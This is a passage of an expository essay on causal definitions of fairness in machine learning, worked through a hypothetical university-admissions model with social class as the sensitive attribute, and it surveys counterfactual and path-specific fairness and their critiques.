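If the university also gave its model a record of class, there would be a fifth route, class → score. The missing arrows are assumptions too. This graph has no arrow from postcode to grades because we assume that moving house would not change anyone's grades.

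Structural equations describe how each variable depends on its direct causes. Let *C* be 1 for high-class applicants and 0 for everyone else. Let *P* be the amount an applicant's school spends per pupil, in thousands of pounds above the national average, and let *X* be the applicant's grades in points. Suppose

*P* = 4*C* + *N*ₚ

*X* = *βC* + *γP* + *N*ₓ, with *β* = 3 and *γ* = 0.5

Here *N*ₚ and *N*ₓ stand for all other influences, such as a scholarship to a well-funded school or the applicant's ability, and both are unrelated to class. Being high-class adds 3 points to an applicant's grades directly, perhaps through tutoring, and 0.5 × 4 = 2 points through school.

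The intervention do(*P* = *p*) replaces the equation for school with *P* = *p* and leaves the other equation alone. On the graph, this deletes the arrow from class to school. Raising a school's spending by £1,000 per pupil therefore raises grades by 0.5 points. A regression of grades on spending alone would give a larger slope because of omitted-variable bias. If half the applicants are high-class and *N*ₚ has a variance of 4, the slope is 0.875.

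Observed rates can also hide an effect completely. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system for firing teachers. It fires 5.8% of teachers whose pupils had low scores at the start of the year and the same share of those whose pupils had high scores. But in rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and under 7% of those with high-scoring ones. Few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have low-scoring classes, so this difference hardly shows in the overall rates. If every teacher had a low-scoring class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a high-scoring one.

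### Resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes two definitions that start from opposite presumptions. Under the sceptical one, every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is a variable that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

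For example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied in 1973 and 34% of the women. Women applied more often to competitive departments, and individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rates. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own would treat it as a resolving variable and find no discrimination in the overall gap.

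A score *Ŷ* exhibits unresolved discrimination if the graph contains a route

*C* → *V*₁ → … → *V*ₖ → *Ŷ*

on which none of the variables *V*₁ to *V*ₖ is resolving. For the admissions graph, the verdict on each input depends on which variables the university accepts as resolving:

| Resolving variables | Using school | Using postcode | Using grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
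| Grades | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| School | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| School and grades | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

A university that treats grades as a resolving variable accepts the effects of tutoring and better schools on those grades. It can therefore use grades in full, even though upper-class applicants have a 5-point advantage, but it can't give extra credit for the school an applicant attended.

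If school is accepted but grades are not, the problem with grades is the direct arrow from class, which adds 3 points. A university with a record of class could subtract those points and use *X* − 3*C*. If the university has no such record, Kilbertus and colleagues find no general way to remove the direct effect while keeping the effect that passes through school. In the linear case, the obvious solution is to give grades no weight, but this has the odd result that the university would choose applicants by their school alone.

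They also prove that data alone can't generally show whether a score exhibits unresolved discrimination. They construct two sets of equations that produce identical data. In the first, the best prediction depends only on a resolving variable. In the second, the best prediction adds the sensitive attribute to a different variable, and the sum always equals the resolving variable. Only the second prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination, but an auditor couldn't tell from the data which set of equations produced it.

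### Proxy discrimination and the linear repair

The other definition from Kilbertus and colleagues starts from what they call the benevolent viewpoint. It accepts every route from class to the score except those that pass through a variable someone has labelled a proxy. If the university labels school as a proxy, a score passes the test for proxy discrimination when do(*P* = *p*) gives the same distribution of scores for every *p*. This rules out a score based only on school. It also rules out a score based only on grades, because grades depend partly on school. A score based on both can pass. Suppose

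*Ŷ* = *aP* + *bX*

Substituting the equation for grades gives

*Ŷ* = (*a* + *bγ*)*P* + *bβC* + *bN*ₓ

An intervention on school changes *P* but not *C* or *N*ₓ, so school has no effect on the score when *a* = −*bγ*. With *γ* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the weight on school is −0.5, and the score is

*Ŷ* = *X* − 0.5*P* = 3*C* + *N*ₓ

If an applicant had attended a school that spent £4,000 more per pupil, her grades would have been 2 points higher and the university would have subtracted 2 more points, leaving her score unchanged. Of two applicants with the same grades, the one whose school spent less scores higher. English universities achieve a similar effect by accepting lower grades from disadvantaged applicants.

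The university needs to know the applicant's school to subtract its effect. If it deleted school from the model, the score would be some multiple of *X*, and school would still affect it through grades. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that unawareness, which means leaving the proxy out of the model, avoids proxy discrimination if no directed path leads from the proxy to a feature the model uses. This holds for postcode on the admissions graph, so if the university labelled postcode as a proxy, it could leave it out. But if living in certain postcodes helped children get into better schools, the graph would need an arrow from postcode to school, and leaving out postcode would no longer be enough.

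The repair removes the effect of school but leaves the 3 points that class adds to grades directly. Under the benevolent viewpoint this is acceptable, because nobody has labelled that route a proxy. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar remainder. It changed every decision it flagged as biased to the one the person would have received without the influence of the variables labelled as proxies. In a standard dataset of American incomes, women's rate of favourable decisions had been 8% of men's. The correction raised this to 45%, still below the usual 80% threshold. The rest of the gap came through variables labelled as merit, such as education and hours worked.

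The repair also depends on a correct value of *γ*. A university that estimated it by regressing grades on school spending alone would get 0.875 and subtract too much. Each extra £1,000 of spending would then lower an applicant's score by 0.375 points. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against subtracting what a proxy *predicts* about a feature when the aim is to subtract what it *causes*. The two differ here because class influences both school and grades.

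### The same applicant in a different class

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to a particular person. A score is counterfactually fair if

Pr[*Ŷ*(*C* ← *c*) = *y* | *r*, *c*] = Pr[*Ŷ*(*C* ← *c′*) = *y* | *r*, *c*]

for every score *y* and every alternative class *c′*. Here *c* is the applicant's actual class, *r* is everything else on record about her, and *Ŷ*(*C* ← *c′*) is the score she would have received if her class had been *c′*.

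Ann, a hypothetical applicant, is not high-class and has 12 points. Her school spends £1,000 more per pupil than average. The calculation has three steps.

1. Abduction uses Ann's records to work out her background factors. For school, *N*ₚ = 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. For grades, *N*ₓ = 12 − 3 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = 11.5.
2. Action changes her class from 0 to 1.
3. Prediction puts the new class and the old background factors back into the equations. Her school would have spent 4 + 1 = 5 thousand pounds above average, and her grades would have been 3 + 0.5 × 5 + 11.5 = 17.

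The table applies five scoring rules to Ann. The last column tests for proxy discrimination by showing how her score would change if only her school had been different.

| Score | Ann's score | Her score if high-class | Change if her school spent £4,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 12 | 17 | +2 |
| *X* − 0.5*P* | 11.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| *X* − 3*C* | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| *X* − 5*C* | 12 | 12 | +2 |
| *X* − 3*C* − 0.5*P* | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

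Neither definition implies the other. The linear repair, *X* − 0.5*P*, involves no proxy discrimination based on school but is not counterfactually fair. The score *X* − 5*C* is counterfactually fair but still rewards Ann for going to a better-funded school than her class would predict. Only the last rule satisfies both definitions.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a score is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence, directly or indirectly. The admissions graph has no such variables on record, because class influences school, postcode and grades. The university can't use these directly, but it can use what remains of them after removing the effect of class. It may also use the causes of class, which can look like a loophole. If *C* were the applicant's own current class, for example, the university could use her parents' income. Kusner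 and colleagues reply that the sensitive attribute would then be poorly chosen, and should include its own causes.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tries three ways to apply its definition when predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students from an entrance test and earlier college grades. The sensitive attributes are race and sex.

The most cautious way to meet a causal definition of fairness is to predict only from recorded variables that the protected attributes don't influence. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) finds no such variables in its law school data, because it assumes that race and sex affect both the test and the grades. A second method assumes that an unrecorded factor, which the paper calls knowledge, influences all the results. This method estimates each student's knowledge from the records and bases the prediction on that estimate. *Counterfactually Fair Regression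 via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same model of knowledge for its own experiments on law students.

The approach with the strongest assumptions resembles the score *X* − 5*C*. Kusner and colleagues predicted each student's test score and college grades from race and sex, subtracted the predictions from the actual results, and used the differences to predict first-year grades. A university could find the 5 in the same way, by regressing grades on class, without separating the effect of school from that of tutoring.

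The typical error was 0.873 for the model that used every variable and 0.894 for the model that left out race and sex. Two models were designed to be counterfactually fair. The one that used the remainders had an error of 0.918, and the one that used estimated knowledge had an error of 0.929, about 5% and 6% larger than that of the most accurate model. These two models are counterfactually fair only if the assumed causal graph is right, which the experiment did not check.

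#### Why the sensitive attribute may have to be an input

A university that deletes class from its data may be unable to correct grades for private tutoring. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem in car insurance. In their example, members of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and they have more accidents. An insurer that considers only the colour of the car will charge members of that race too much. If it also considers race, an ordinary linear regression subtracts the part of the preference for red cars that race explains and leaves an estimate of aggression.

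Adding the attribute works this well in the example only because race has no effect on accidents. If class affects students' results at university, an ordinary regression that includes class will also use it to predict those results. To avoid this, the university would have to use class only to adjust the other inputs.

#### Individuals and averages

Counterfactual fairness applies to each person, which makes it stricter than a rule about averages. An admissions system could favour half of the poorer applicants because of their class and penalise the other half by the same amount. The average effect of class would be zero, but the system would fail the counterfactual test for every one of those applicants.

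In many models, the definition also implies equal outcomes across groups. The scores *X* − 5*C* and *X* − 3*C* − 0.5*P* depend only on background factors unrelated to class, so their distribution is the same in both classes. A university with a single cutoff would therefore admit the same share of applicants from each class. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of the Berkeley case without hidden common causes. A university using this standard would have to remove the whole effect of class on grades, including the part that came from better teaching.

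### Fair and unfair routes

Path-specific fairness lets the university object to some of the routes from class to the score and accept others. Let Π be the set of routes it considers unfair. The definition requires

E[*Ŷ*(Π, *c′*) | *r*, *c*] = E[*Ŷ* | *r*, *c*]

where *Ŷ*(Π, *c′*) is the score an applicant would receive if class had the value *c′* along the routes in Π and kept its actual value along the others. If Π contains every route, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out, this becomes counterfactual fairness.

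Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of hiring at a construction company. Gender may influence how many children applicants have and how well they do on a strength test. Nabi and Shpitser consider it unfair for gender to affect hiring directly or through the number of children, but fair for it to do so through the test. For an accounting job, they would consider the effect through the test unfair too.

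On the admissions graph, a university might decide that what pupils learn at school should count but that a school's name and private tutoring should not. It would accept class → school → grades → score and reject the other routes. The verdict on school then depends on how the university uses it. The model can reward the effect of school on grades, but it can't add points for the school itself. The verdict on grades is also mixed, because a score of *X* includes the unfair effect of tutoring. With *X*(*c*, *P*(*c′*)) for the grades an applicant would have if class had the value *c* except in its effect on school, where it had the value *c′*, the unfair effect is

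E[*X*(1, *P*(0))] − E[*X*(0, *P*(0))] = *β* = 3

The acceptable effect through school is

E[*X*(0, *P*(1))] − E[*X*(0, *P*(0))] = 4*γ* = 2

The score *X* − 3*C* keeps the 2 points and removes the 3. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) splits an effect in a similar way. It finds that about twice as much of a protected feature's effect passes through occupation as through weekly working hours, although both effects are small.

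#### Two ways to remove the unfair part

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model as closely as possible to the data while keeping the unfair effect within chosen limits. They tested this on records from Broward County, Florida, where courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. They treated the direct effect of race as unfair and its effect through previous convictions as fair. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from Caucasian to African-American multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then required this figure to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. This reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, a smaller drop than leaving out race, which reduced it to 64.0%.

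Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that Nabi and Shpitser's approach ignores too much about the individual, because its predictions average over any variable that lies on an unfair route. For example, a university that considered the effect of tutoring unfair might have to ignore an applicant's own grades and use an average instead.

Chiappa and Gillam correct the grades. Suppose a high-class applicant, Ben, has the same background factors as Ann, so his school spends £5,000 above average and he has 17 points. To remove only the effect of tutoring, the university keeps his school and background factors but sets class to 0 where it directly affects grades. His corrected grades are 0.5 × 5 + 11.5 = 14. If the university also objects to the effect of class on school, it first corrects his school's spending from £5,000 to £1,000 above average, and his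 grades become 0.5 × 1 + 11.5 = 12.

Chiappa and Gillam make a related criticism of the linear repair, which removes school's entire effect on an applicant's grades, including the part that class didn't cause. Ann's school spends £1,000 more than expected for her class, perhaps because she won a scholarship. The linear repair subtracts the half-point she gained from the extra spending, while their correction would let her keep it. If the only problem is that class determines who attends which school, Ann should keep the half-point, but if the university thinks no applicant should benefit from a richer school, it should subtract the half-point.

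### When class is missing from the records

Computing the scores that subtract 3*C* or 5*C* requires a record of each applicant's class, which universities seldom have. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that auditors can't directly apply counterfactual measures when demographic information is incomplete. Much recent work tries to address this problem.

The simplest approach is to guess class from other variables and treat the guess as the truth. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score unrelated to the best guess may still be related to the real attribute. Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from four areas, where 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of applicants are high-class. The best guess is that everyone in the first two areas is high-class and nobody in the others is. If a university admits everyone from the 90% and 40% areas, it admits half of each guessed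 group and appears fair. But 65% of the people it admits are high-class, compared with 35% of those it rejects.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that errors in guessed race make regressions mix the effects of different groups and tend to shrink the estimated disparities, even when most guesses are right.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, look for hidden groups in a set of proxy variables and estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group, instead of making a single guess. They then remove from the other inputs what those probabilities explain. They prove that this method can recover the groups under certain assumptions about the data, but a university would still have to judge whether the groups are social classes or something else the proxies have in common, such as region.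 The method also removes a statistical association rather than a particular causal effect, so it can't distinguish between tutoring and teaching.

#### Estimating the effect of school without a record of class

The linear repair doesn't subtract class, so it needs only *γ*, the effect of school on grades. Class makes *γ* hard to estimate because it is a confounder, a common cause of school and grades. Proximal causal inference can estimate such an effect when the confounder is missing but two kinds of proxy for it are available. As *ProximalFM* (2026) explains, one proxy may be directly related to the supposed cause, here school, and the other may directly influence the outcome, here grades.

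Postcode, *L*, could be the proxy on the school side. The hours an applicant spent in paid work during term, *W*, could be the one on the grades side. Suppose *W* = *ωC* + *N*, where *N* is unrelated to the other variables. Among applicants with a given school and postcode, average working hours are then proportional to the share who are high-class. It follows that

E[*X* | *P*, *L*] = *γP* + (*β*/*ω*) E[*W* | *P*, *L*]

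The university can estimate both averages without knowing anyone's class. It would first predict working hours from school and postcode, then regress grades on school and the predicted hours. The weight on school would be *γ*.

This works only if postcode has no direct effect on grades or working hours, and school has no direct effect on working hours. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, notes that existing methods of this kind require someone to assign each proxy its role and are hard to use with many proxies. Jung's alternative learns a compact summary of the proxies and other variables that makes the compared groups similar, then adjusts for it. With either method, the university would obtain *γ* but not each applicant's class, so it could make the linear repair but not calculate *X* − 5*C*.

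#### Uncertain effects and uncertain graphs

Sometimes the data and the causal graph are not enough to determine an effect. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing common cause, finding good proxies for it, or calculating bounds on the effect. They reject deleting arrows until the effect can be calculated, because a model that is fair in the altered graph may not be fair in reality.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate such limits. Their method finds the graphs compatible with the data, discards those that contradict what experts know, simulates many values of the unfair effect under each remaining graph, and reports a range. They also separate the direct and indirect effects of an attribute from its spurious effect, a gap due to common causes. In the COMPAS data, they found a positive spurious effect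 on the risk scores of African-American defendants. If region influenced both class and grades, some of the gap in admissions would also be spurious, and counterfactual fairness would not require the university to remove it.

*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) also deals with incomplete records. It adds hidden variables to the model and then adjusts the data to block the influences that a user considers unacceptable.

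Researchers can also draw different graphs for the same data. For the law students, *FairPFN* (2025) adds two arrows to Kusner and colleagues' graph, one from college grades to the entrance test and one from the test to first-year grades. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* provides tools for measuring how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes if the graph omits a common cause.

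The choice of graph can change whether an individual decision is judged fair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes an audit that counts how many rejections would become acceptances if the sensitive attribute were different. Suppose the university admits everyone with at least 16 points. It rejects Ann, who has 12, but on the admissions graph she would have had 17 if she were high-class, so the audit counts her. An auditor who left out the arrow from class to grades would attribute the whole link between school and grades to school, using the slope of 0.875. Ann's estimated grades if she were high-class would then be 12 + 0.875 × 4 = 15.5, which is below the cutoff, so the audit would not count her.

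## Do causal methods work when the attribute is class?

A university can say that Ann, the hypothetical applicant with 12 points, would have had 17 in a higher class only if it assumes that her class could change while she stayed the same person. It also has to know the right causal graph and decide which routes from class to grades are acceptable. Critics question all three steps, and some add that a university that satisfied the causal definitions of fairness could end up with fewer graduates and fewer poor students.

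### Is class a separate cause?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that causal graphs misrepresent what sex and race are. The same argument could be applied to class.

1. A causal graph treats each arrow as a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the others as they were. Researchers call this assumption modularity.
2. Schooling, address and occupation are parts of a person's class as well as effects of it.
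3. Changing the parts of a thing can change what the thing is.
4. So nobody can change class while holding its parts fixed, and "the same person in a different class" has no clear meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with Catholicism. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, and an intervention sends all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. In the graph, Catholicism is unchanged and keeps its other effects, but in reality it would become a different religion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing the religion, because their claim is about the category.

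Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who disliked attached earlobes would be irrational, and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. Part of the social meaning of sex is that people associate mathematics with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore object to treating choice of department at Berkeley as an effect that a researcher can separate from sex.

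The argument seems stronger for a person's current class than for sex. Some bodily differences would remain if every social pattern connected with sex disappeared, but without income, wealth, education, occupation and esteem, there would be no class left for the graph to represent. A graduate's degree is part of her current class, so an arrow from her class to her degree runs partly from the degree to itself.

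The argument is weaker for the class someone was born into. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that causes come before their effects, while the parts of a thing exist together. Parents' income when a child is five comes before the child's secondary schooling, and a government could raise that income by giving the family money. "Parental income affects schooling" is therefore an ordinary, testable causal claim.

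This suggests replacing class with a specific component of it. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects a related argument that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no single intervention clearly controls them all. Silva is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that single components have effects and still deny that those effects add up to the effect of class.

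The choice of component can also change the conclusion. Suppose parents' income explains the £4,000 gap in school spending, while parents' education explains the 3 points that class adds to grades directly. The university admits everyone with at least 16 points.

| What changes for Ann | Her school's extra spending per pupil | Her grades | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,000 | 12 | No |
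| Parents' income | £5,000 | 14 | No |
| Parents' education | £1,000 | 15 | No |
| Both | £5,000 | 17 | Yes |

An auditor who changed one component at a time would conclude that neither made a difference to Ann's rejection. Income also has no natural pair of values to compare. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most causal definitions suit categories such as sex, and that a continuous attribute such as age would require comparing too many values to be practical.

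Another option is to change only what the decision-maker perceives. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan and colleagues, mentions studies that do this for race by changing the name on a job application. Rivera and Tilcsik did it for class by listing polo and sailing on résumés. The intervention is clear, but it misses any effect class had on applicants before they applied. For example, listing polo on Ann's form would not change her 12 points.

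Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of audit studies. Law firms presumably respond to polo because of its social meaning, so an audit can't separate the effect of polo from the effect of class. This is a problem for measuring class on its own, but much less of a problem for finding out whether a firm prefers applicants who seem upper-class.

### Which graph is right?

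Even if everyone agrees on what "class" means, several causal graphs may fit the same records and lead to different conclusions about fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* notes that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

Suppose a university has records of 1,000 applicants from two regions and admits everyone with top grades.

| Region and class | Applicants | With top grades |
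|---|---|---|
| South, high-class | 400 | 320 |
| South, not high-class | 100 | 80 |
| North, high-class | 100 | 20 |
| North, not high-class | 400 | 80 |

In total, 68% of high-class applicants have top grades, compared with 32% of the others. Within each region, class makes no difference.

One explanation is that the South has better-paid jobs for parents and better schools for children. The graph is

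class ← region → grades

Changing an applicant's class would not change her region or her grades, so the university's rule is counterfactually fair.

Another explanation is that well-off families move south for the schools:

class → region → grades

If a lower-class applicant had been upper-class, her family's chance of living in the South would have been 80% instead of 20%. Her chance of top grades would have been 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% instead of 32%, so the same rule now fails the test.

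Both graphs fit the table perfectly, and no number of extra applicants would help the university choose between them. The university would need a different kind of evidence, such as when and why families moved.

Even if everyone agrees on the graph, the data may not determine the effect of class. Makhlouf and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable if every model with the same graph and the same observed probabilities gives it the same value. If class affects grades and the two also share an unrecorded cause, such as parents' health, the effect of class on grades is generally not identifiable. The same gap in the university's grades could then come from a large effect of class, or from a small effect and a strong shared cause.

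The best reply is that background knowledge can rule out many graphs, and an auditor can report the verdict for each one that remains. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes a test on artificial data in which running a graph-finding algorithm on 100 resamples produced 327 candidate graphs, counting repeats. Specifying that the sensitive attribute came before the other variables reduced the number to 109.

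Dates can help with class in the same way, since a parent's job at a child's birth can't be an effect of the child's grades at 18. In the regional example, this would rule out a third graph, grades → region → class, but leave the two conflicting graphs.

Background assumptions can also make an audit look more certain than it should. In the same test, when the researchers forbade a direct arrow from the sensitive attribute to one of the other variables, the estimates of unfairness fell and the scores varied less between graphs. An auditor who wrongly assumed that class has no direct effect on grades could similarly get a consistent result that understates the unfairness.

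### Who decides which routes are fair?

Path-specific fairness requires a list of acceptable causal paths. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that Plečko and Bareinboim call the variables on these paths "business necessities", while Kilbertus and colleagues call them "resolving variables". The method provides no way to choose these variables.

Grades earned at a well-funded school are a hard case. Suppose Ben, who is high-class, and Chloe, who isn't, are competing for the last place. Ben has 17 points and Chloe has 13. Ben owes 3 of his points to tutoring and 2 to the extra money spent on schooling for applicants of his class. If everyone agrees that the effect of tutoring should not count, Ben has 14 points and still gets the place. If the effect of the extra spending is also removed, he has 12 and Chloe gets it, so the decision depends on whether that effect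 should count.

- If the route through school is acceptable, Ben's corrected grade is 14, and he gets the place.
- If that route is unfair too, his corrected grade is 12, and Chloe gets it.

Ben really did learn more, and a demanding course may assume what he knows. But his parents' money bought part of that knowledge, and Chloe did well without that help. A university will probably choose Ben if it wants the best-prepared students, and Chloe if it wants to reward what applicants made of their chances. More data about them would not settle which aim is right.

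But the university has to make this choice anyway. If it ranks applicants by raw grades, it accepts the effects of both school and tutoring, perhaps without discussing them. If it uses a causal graph, it has to state its choice, and other people can then object. Silva describes value judgements as part of the input to machine learning. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (Mhasawade and Chunara, 2020) says that choosing the fair routes may take discussion between policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists.

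This reply is convincing as long as the graph is detailed enough. The arrow from school to grades covers both good physics teaching and hours of practice on old exam papers. Someone might accept the effect of the teaching and object to the effect of the practice, but this graph can't show them separately. Whoever draws the graph can therefore hide a disputed choice inside a single arrow, and the records may not be detailed enough to split it.

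Silva also points out that class disadvantage may continue after its effect is removed from a prediction. If Ann has to work long hours to support herself at university, a score that ignores her class will overestimate her chance of graduating, and admitting her may not help her. Silva suggests that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for example by helping students who struggle transfer to a course that suits their circumstances. That seems sensible, but it requires money and staff as well as a fair score.

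### Can a fair rule be worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that universities should not use the causal definitions as constraints on admissions, even if they know the right graph. They imagine 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores and preparation for college. The value of admitting an applicant with record *x* is

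*u*(*x*) = Pr(graduates if admitted | *x*) + *λ* · 1[disadvantaged group]

The last term adds *λ* if the applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group. People may disagree about *λ*, which measures how much they care about diversity, but it can't be negative.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly dominated, meaning that everybody with preferences of this kind would choose one particular alternative over it. The result also covers counterfactual fairness and two definitions based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted.

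In one example, counterfactual fairness turns admissions into a lottery. To simplify, suppose there are two classes, rich and poor, and two grades, high and low, and that anyone whose class changed might get either grade.

1. The university starts by admitting every poor applicant with high grades.
2. As rich applicants, some of them would have had high grades and some low. To give them the same chance in both cases, the university must admit every rich applicant.
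3. A poor applicant with low grades would have been certain of a place if she had been rich, so the university must admit her too.

The university can't admit everyone, so the only way to treat applicants the same whichever class they belong to is to give them all the same chance of admission.

A lottery can admit fewer poor students and produce fewer graduates than a policy that considers both class and grades. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places, and 300 of the 500 rich applicants have high grades, compared with 100 of the 500 poor ones. If admitted, 90% of applicants with high grades would graduate, compared with 50% of the rest. A lottery would admit about 50 poor applicants and produce about 66 graduates. If the university instead admitted 60 poor and 40 rich applicants, all with high grades, it would have about 10 more poor students and 24 more graduates.

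#### Assumptions behind the lottery

The lottery result depends on class having unpredictable effects. In the earlier admissions graph, being high-class always adds 5 points, so the university can satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by requiring 17 points from high-class applicants and 12 from the others. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect such uniform effects to be rare. They are probably right about class, since tutoring must help some pupils more than others.

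The result also assumes that class affects every other variable the university uses. If the records included age, and class didn't affect age, the university could select by age but still not by grades. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare averages over broader groups of applicants and so avoid the lottery, but here too there are usually better policies than the ones they allow.

#### Predictions, decisions and values

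Nilforoshan and colleagues apply counterfactual fairness to decisions, as some earlier work had done. Silva, who helped develop the definition, replies that it was meant for predictions. A university could make a fair prediction of each applicant's results and then reserve some places for poor applicants when it decides whom to admit. Silva admits that the original paper's abstract did not clearly distinguish predictions from decisions.

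The reply helps when a university wants to add diversity to a useful prediction. But the reasoning behind the lottery applies to scores as well as to chances of admission. If the university calculates scores from class and grades alone, and the effects of class are unpredictable, it may have to give everyone the same score.

A supporter of counterfactual fairness could also reject the preferences in the example, which include graduation and diversity but place no value on treating Ann as the university would have treated her if she came from another social class. Someone who values that for its own sake might tolerate fewer graduates. It is harder to see why that person would also tolerate fewer poor students, or why Ann should be happy with a lottery.

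*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reworks the admissions example with a different measure, based on how decisions affect people's lives. Many policies that no other policy dominates can score perfectly on this measure, so a university could still choose its own balance between graduates and diversity.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to estimate the consequences of each policy and state the value of diversity directly. Their approach still requires causal knowledge, because the university must predict who would graduate if admitted. The policies they favour also set a different cutoff for each group. A university without a record of class could not apply these cutoffs directly, although it might use a proxy such as free school meals.

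### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal definition of fairness adds little to this requirement.

They first prove that a counterfactually fair score satisfies demographic parity if people's background factors are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The score *X* − 5*C* on the admissions graph is an example. Kusner and colleagues had described similar conditions in an appendix.

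The condition fails in the regional example if region affects both class and grades, because region is then a background factor related to class. In that case, admitting everyone with top grades is counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity.

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that a score satisfying demographic parity can be made to count as counterfactually fair by construction. A university with such a score can define each applicant's hidden background factor as the score itself, and draw a graph in which class doesn't affect that factor.

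Silva objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause. Suppose grades follow a bell curve in each of two social classes, and the university scores each applicant by how many standard deviations her grades are above or below her own class's average. The scores then have the same distribution in both classes.

If an applicant scores 2, meaning 2 standard deviations above the average for her class, her score is counterfactually fair only if she would have been just as far above average in the other class. Let *ρ* be the correlation between applicants' standing in their actual class and the standing they would have had in the other. If *ρ* is 0.5, her expected score in the other class is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so her score isn't counterfactually fair. Nobody can measure *ρ*, even by experiment, because no applicant grows up in both classes.

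The two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider someone who starts with a score and is free to build a model around it. Silva treats the model as a claim about the world that could be wrong. Silva's approach is safer for an audit, because a university that could draw its graph after choosing its score could declare any score counterfactually fair as long as it satisfied demographic parity.

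Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on several datasets and found that two simple methods beat three existing methods based on Kusner and colleagues' work on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the simple methods rescales each group's predictions to the same average and spread, which keeps people in the same order within their group. But for one of the existing methods, Rosenblatt and Witter used a model that only left out the protected attributes. Silva objects that this is unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was designed to replace.

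The simple methods might appeal to a university that wants equal results for each social class and doesn't want to defend a causal graph. The university would still need a record of class, and the methods would remove the whole gap in scores, including any part that class didn't cause.

### Applied studies of class

Few applied causal studies have treated class as the sensitive attribute. The closest is by Mhasawade and Chunara, who predict people's income and treat the socioeconomic status of their neighbourhood as sensitive, alongside individual attributes such as perceived race. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person been advantaged in both respects.

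Mhasawade and Chunara argue that correcting only for individual attributes leaves some unfairness in place. They cite research finding that sepsis patients from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to be readmitted to hospital, even when their individual risk factors were the same. They build on Chiappa's method of correcting effects that pass along unfair causal paths, and report that their version can reduce unfairness at both the individual and neighbourhood levels while maintaining the model's performance.

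Their method doesn't work if an individual variable affects the neighbourhood variable. In their example, a person's income helps determine the average income of the neighbourhood, which affects local education. This makes the method hard to apply to class, because families with more money can also choose where to live. They also assume that the graph is correct and has no unrecorded common causes, so the study can't show how well the method would work if those assumptions were false.

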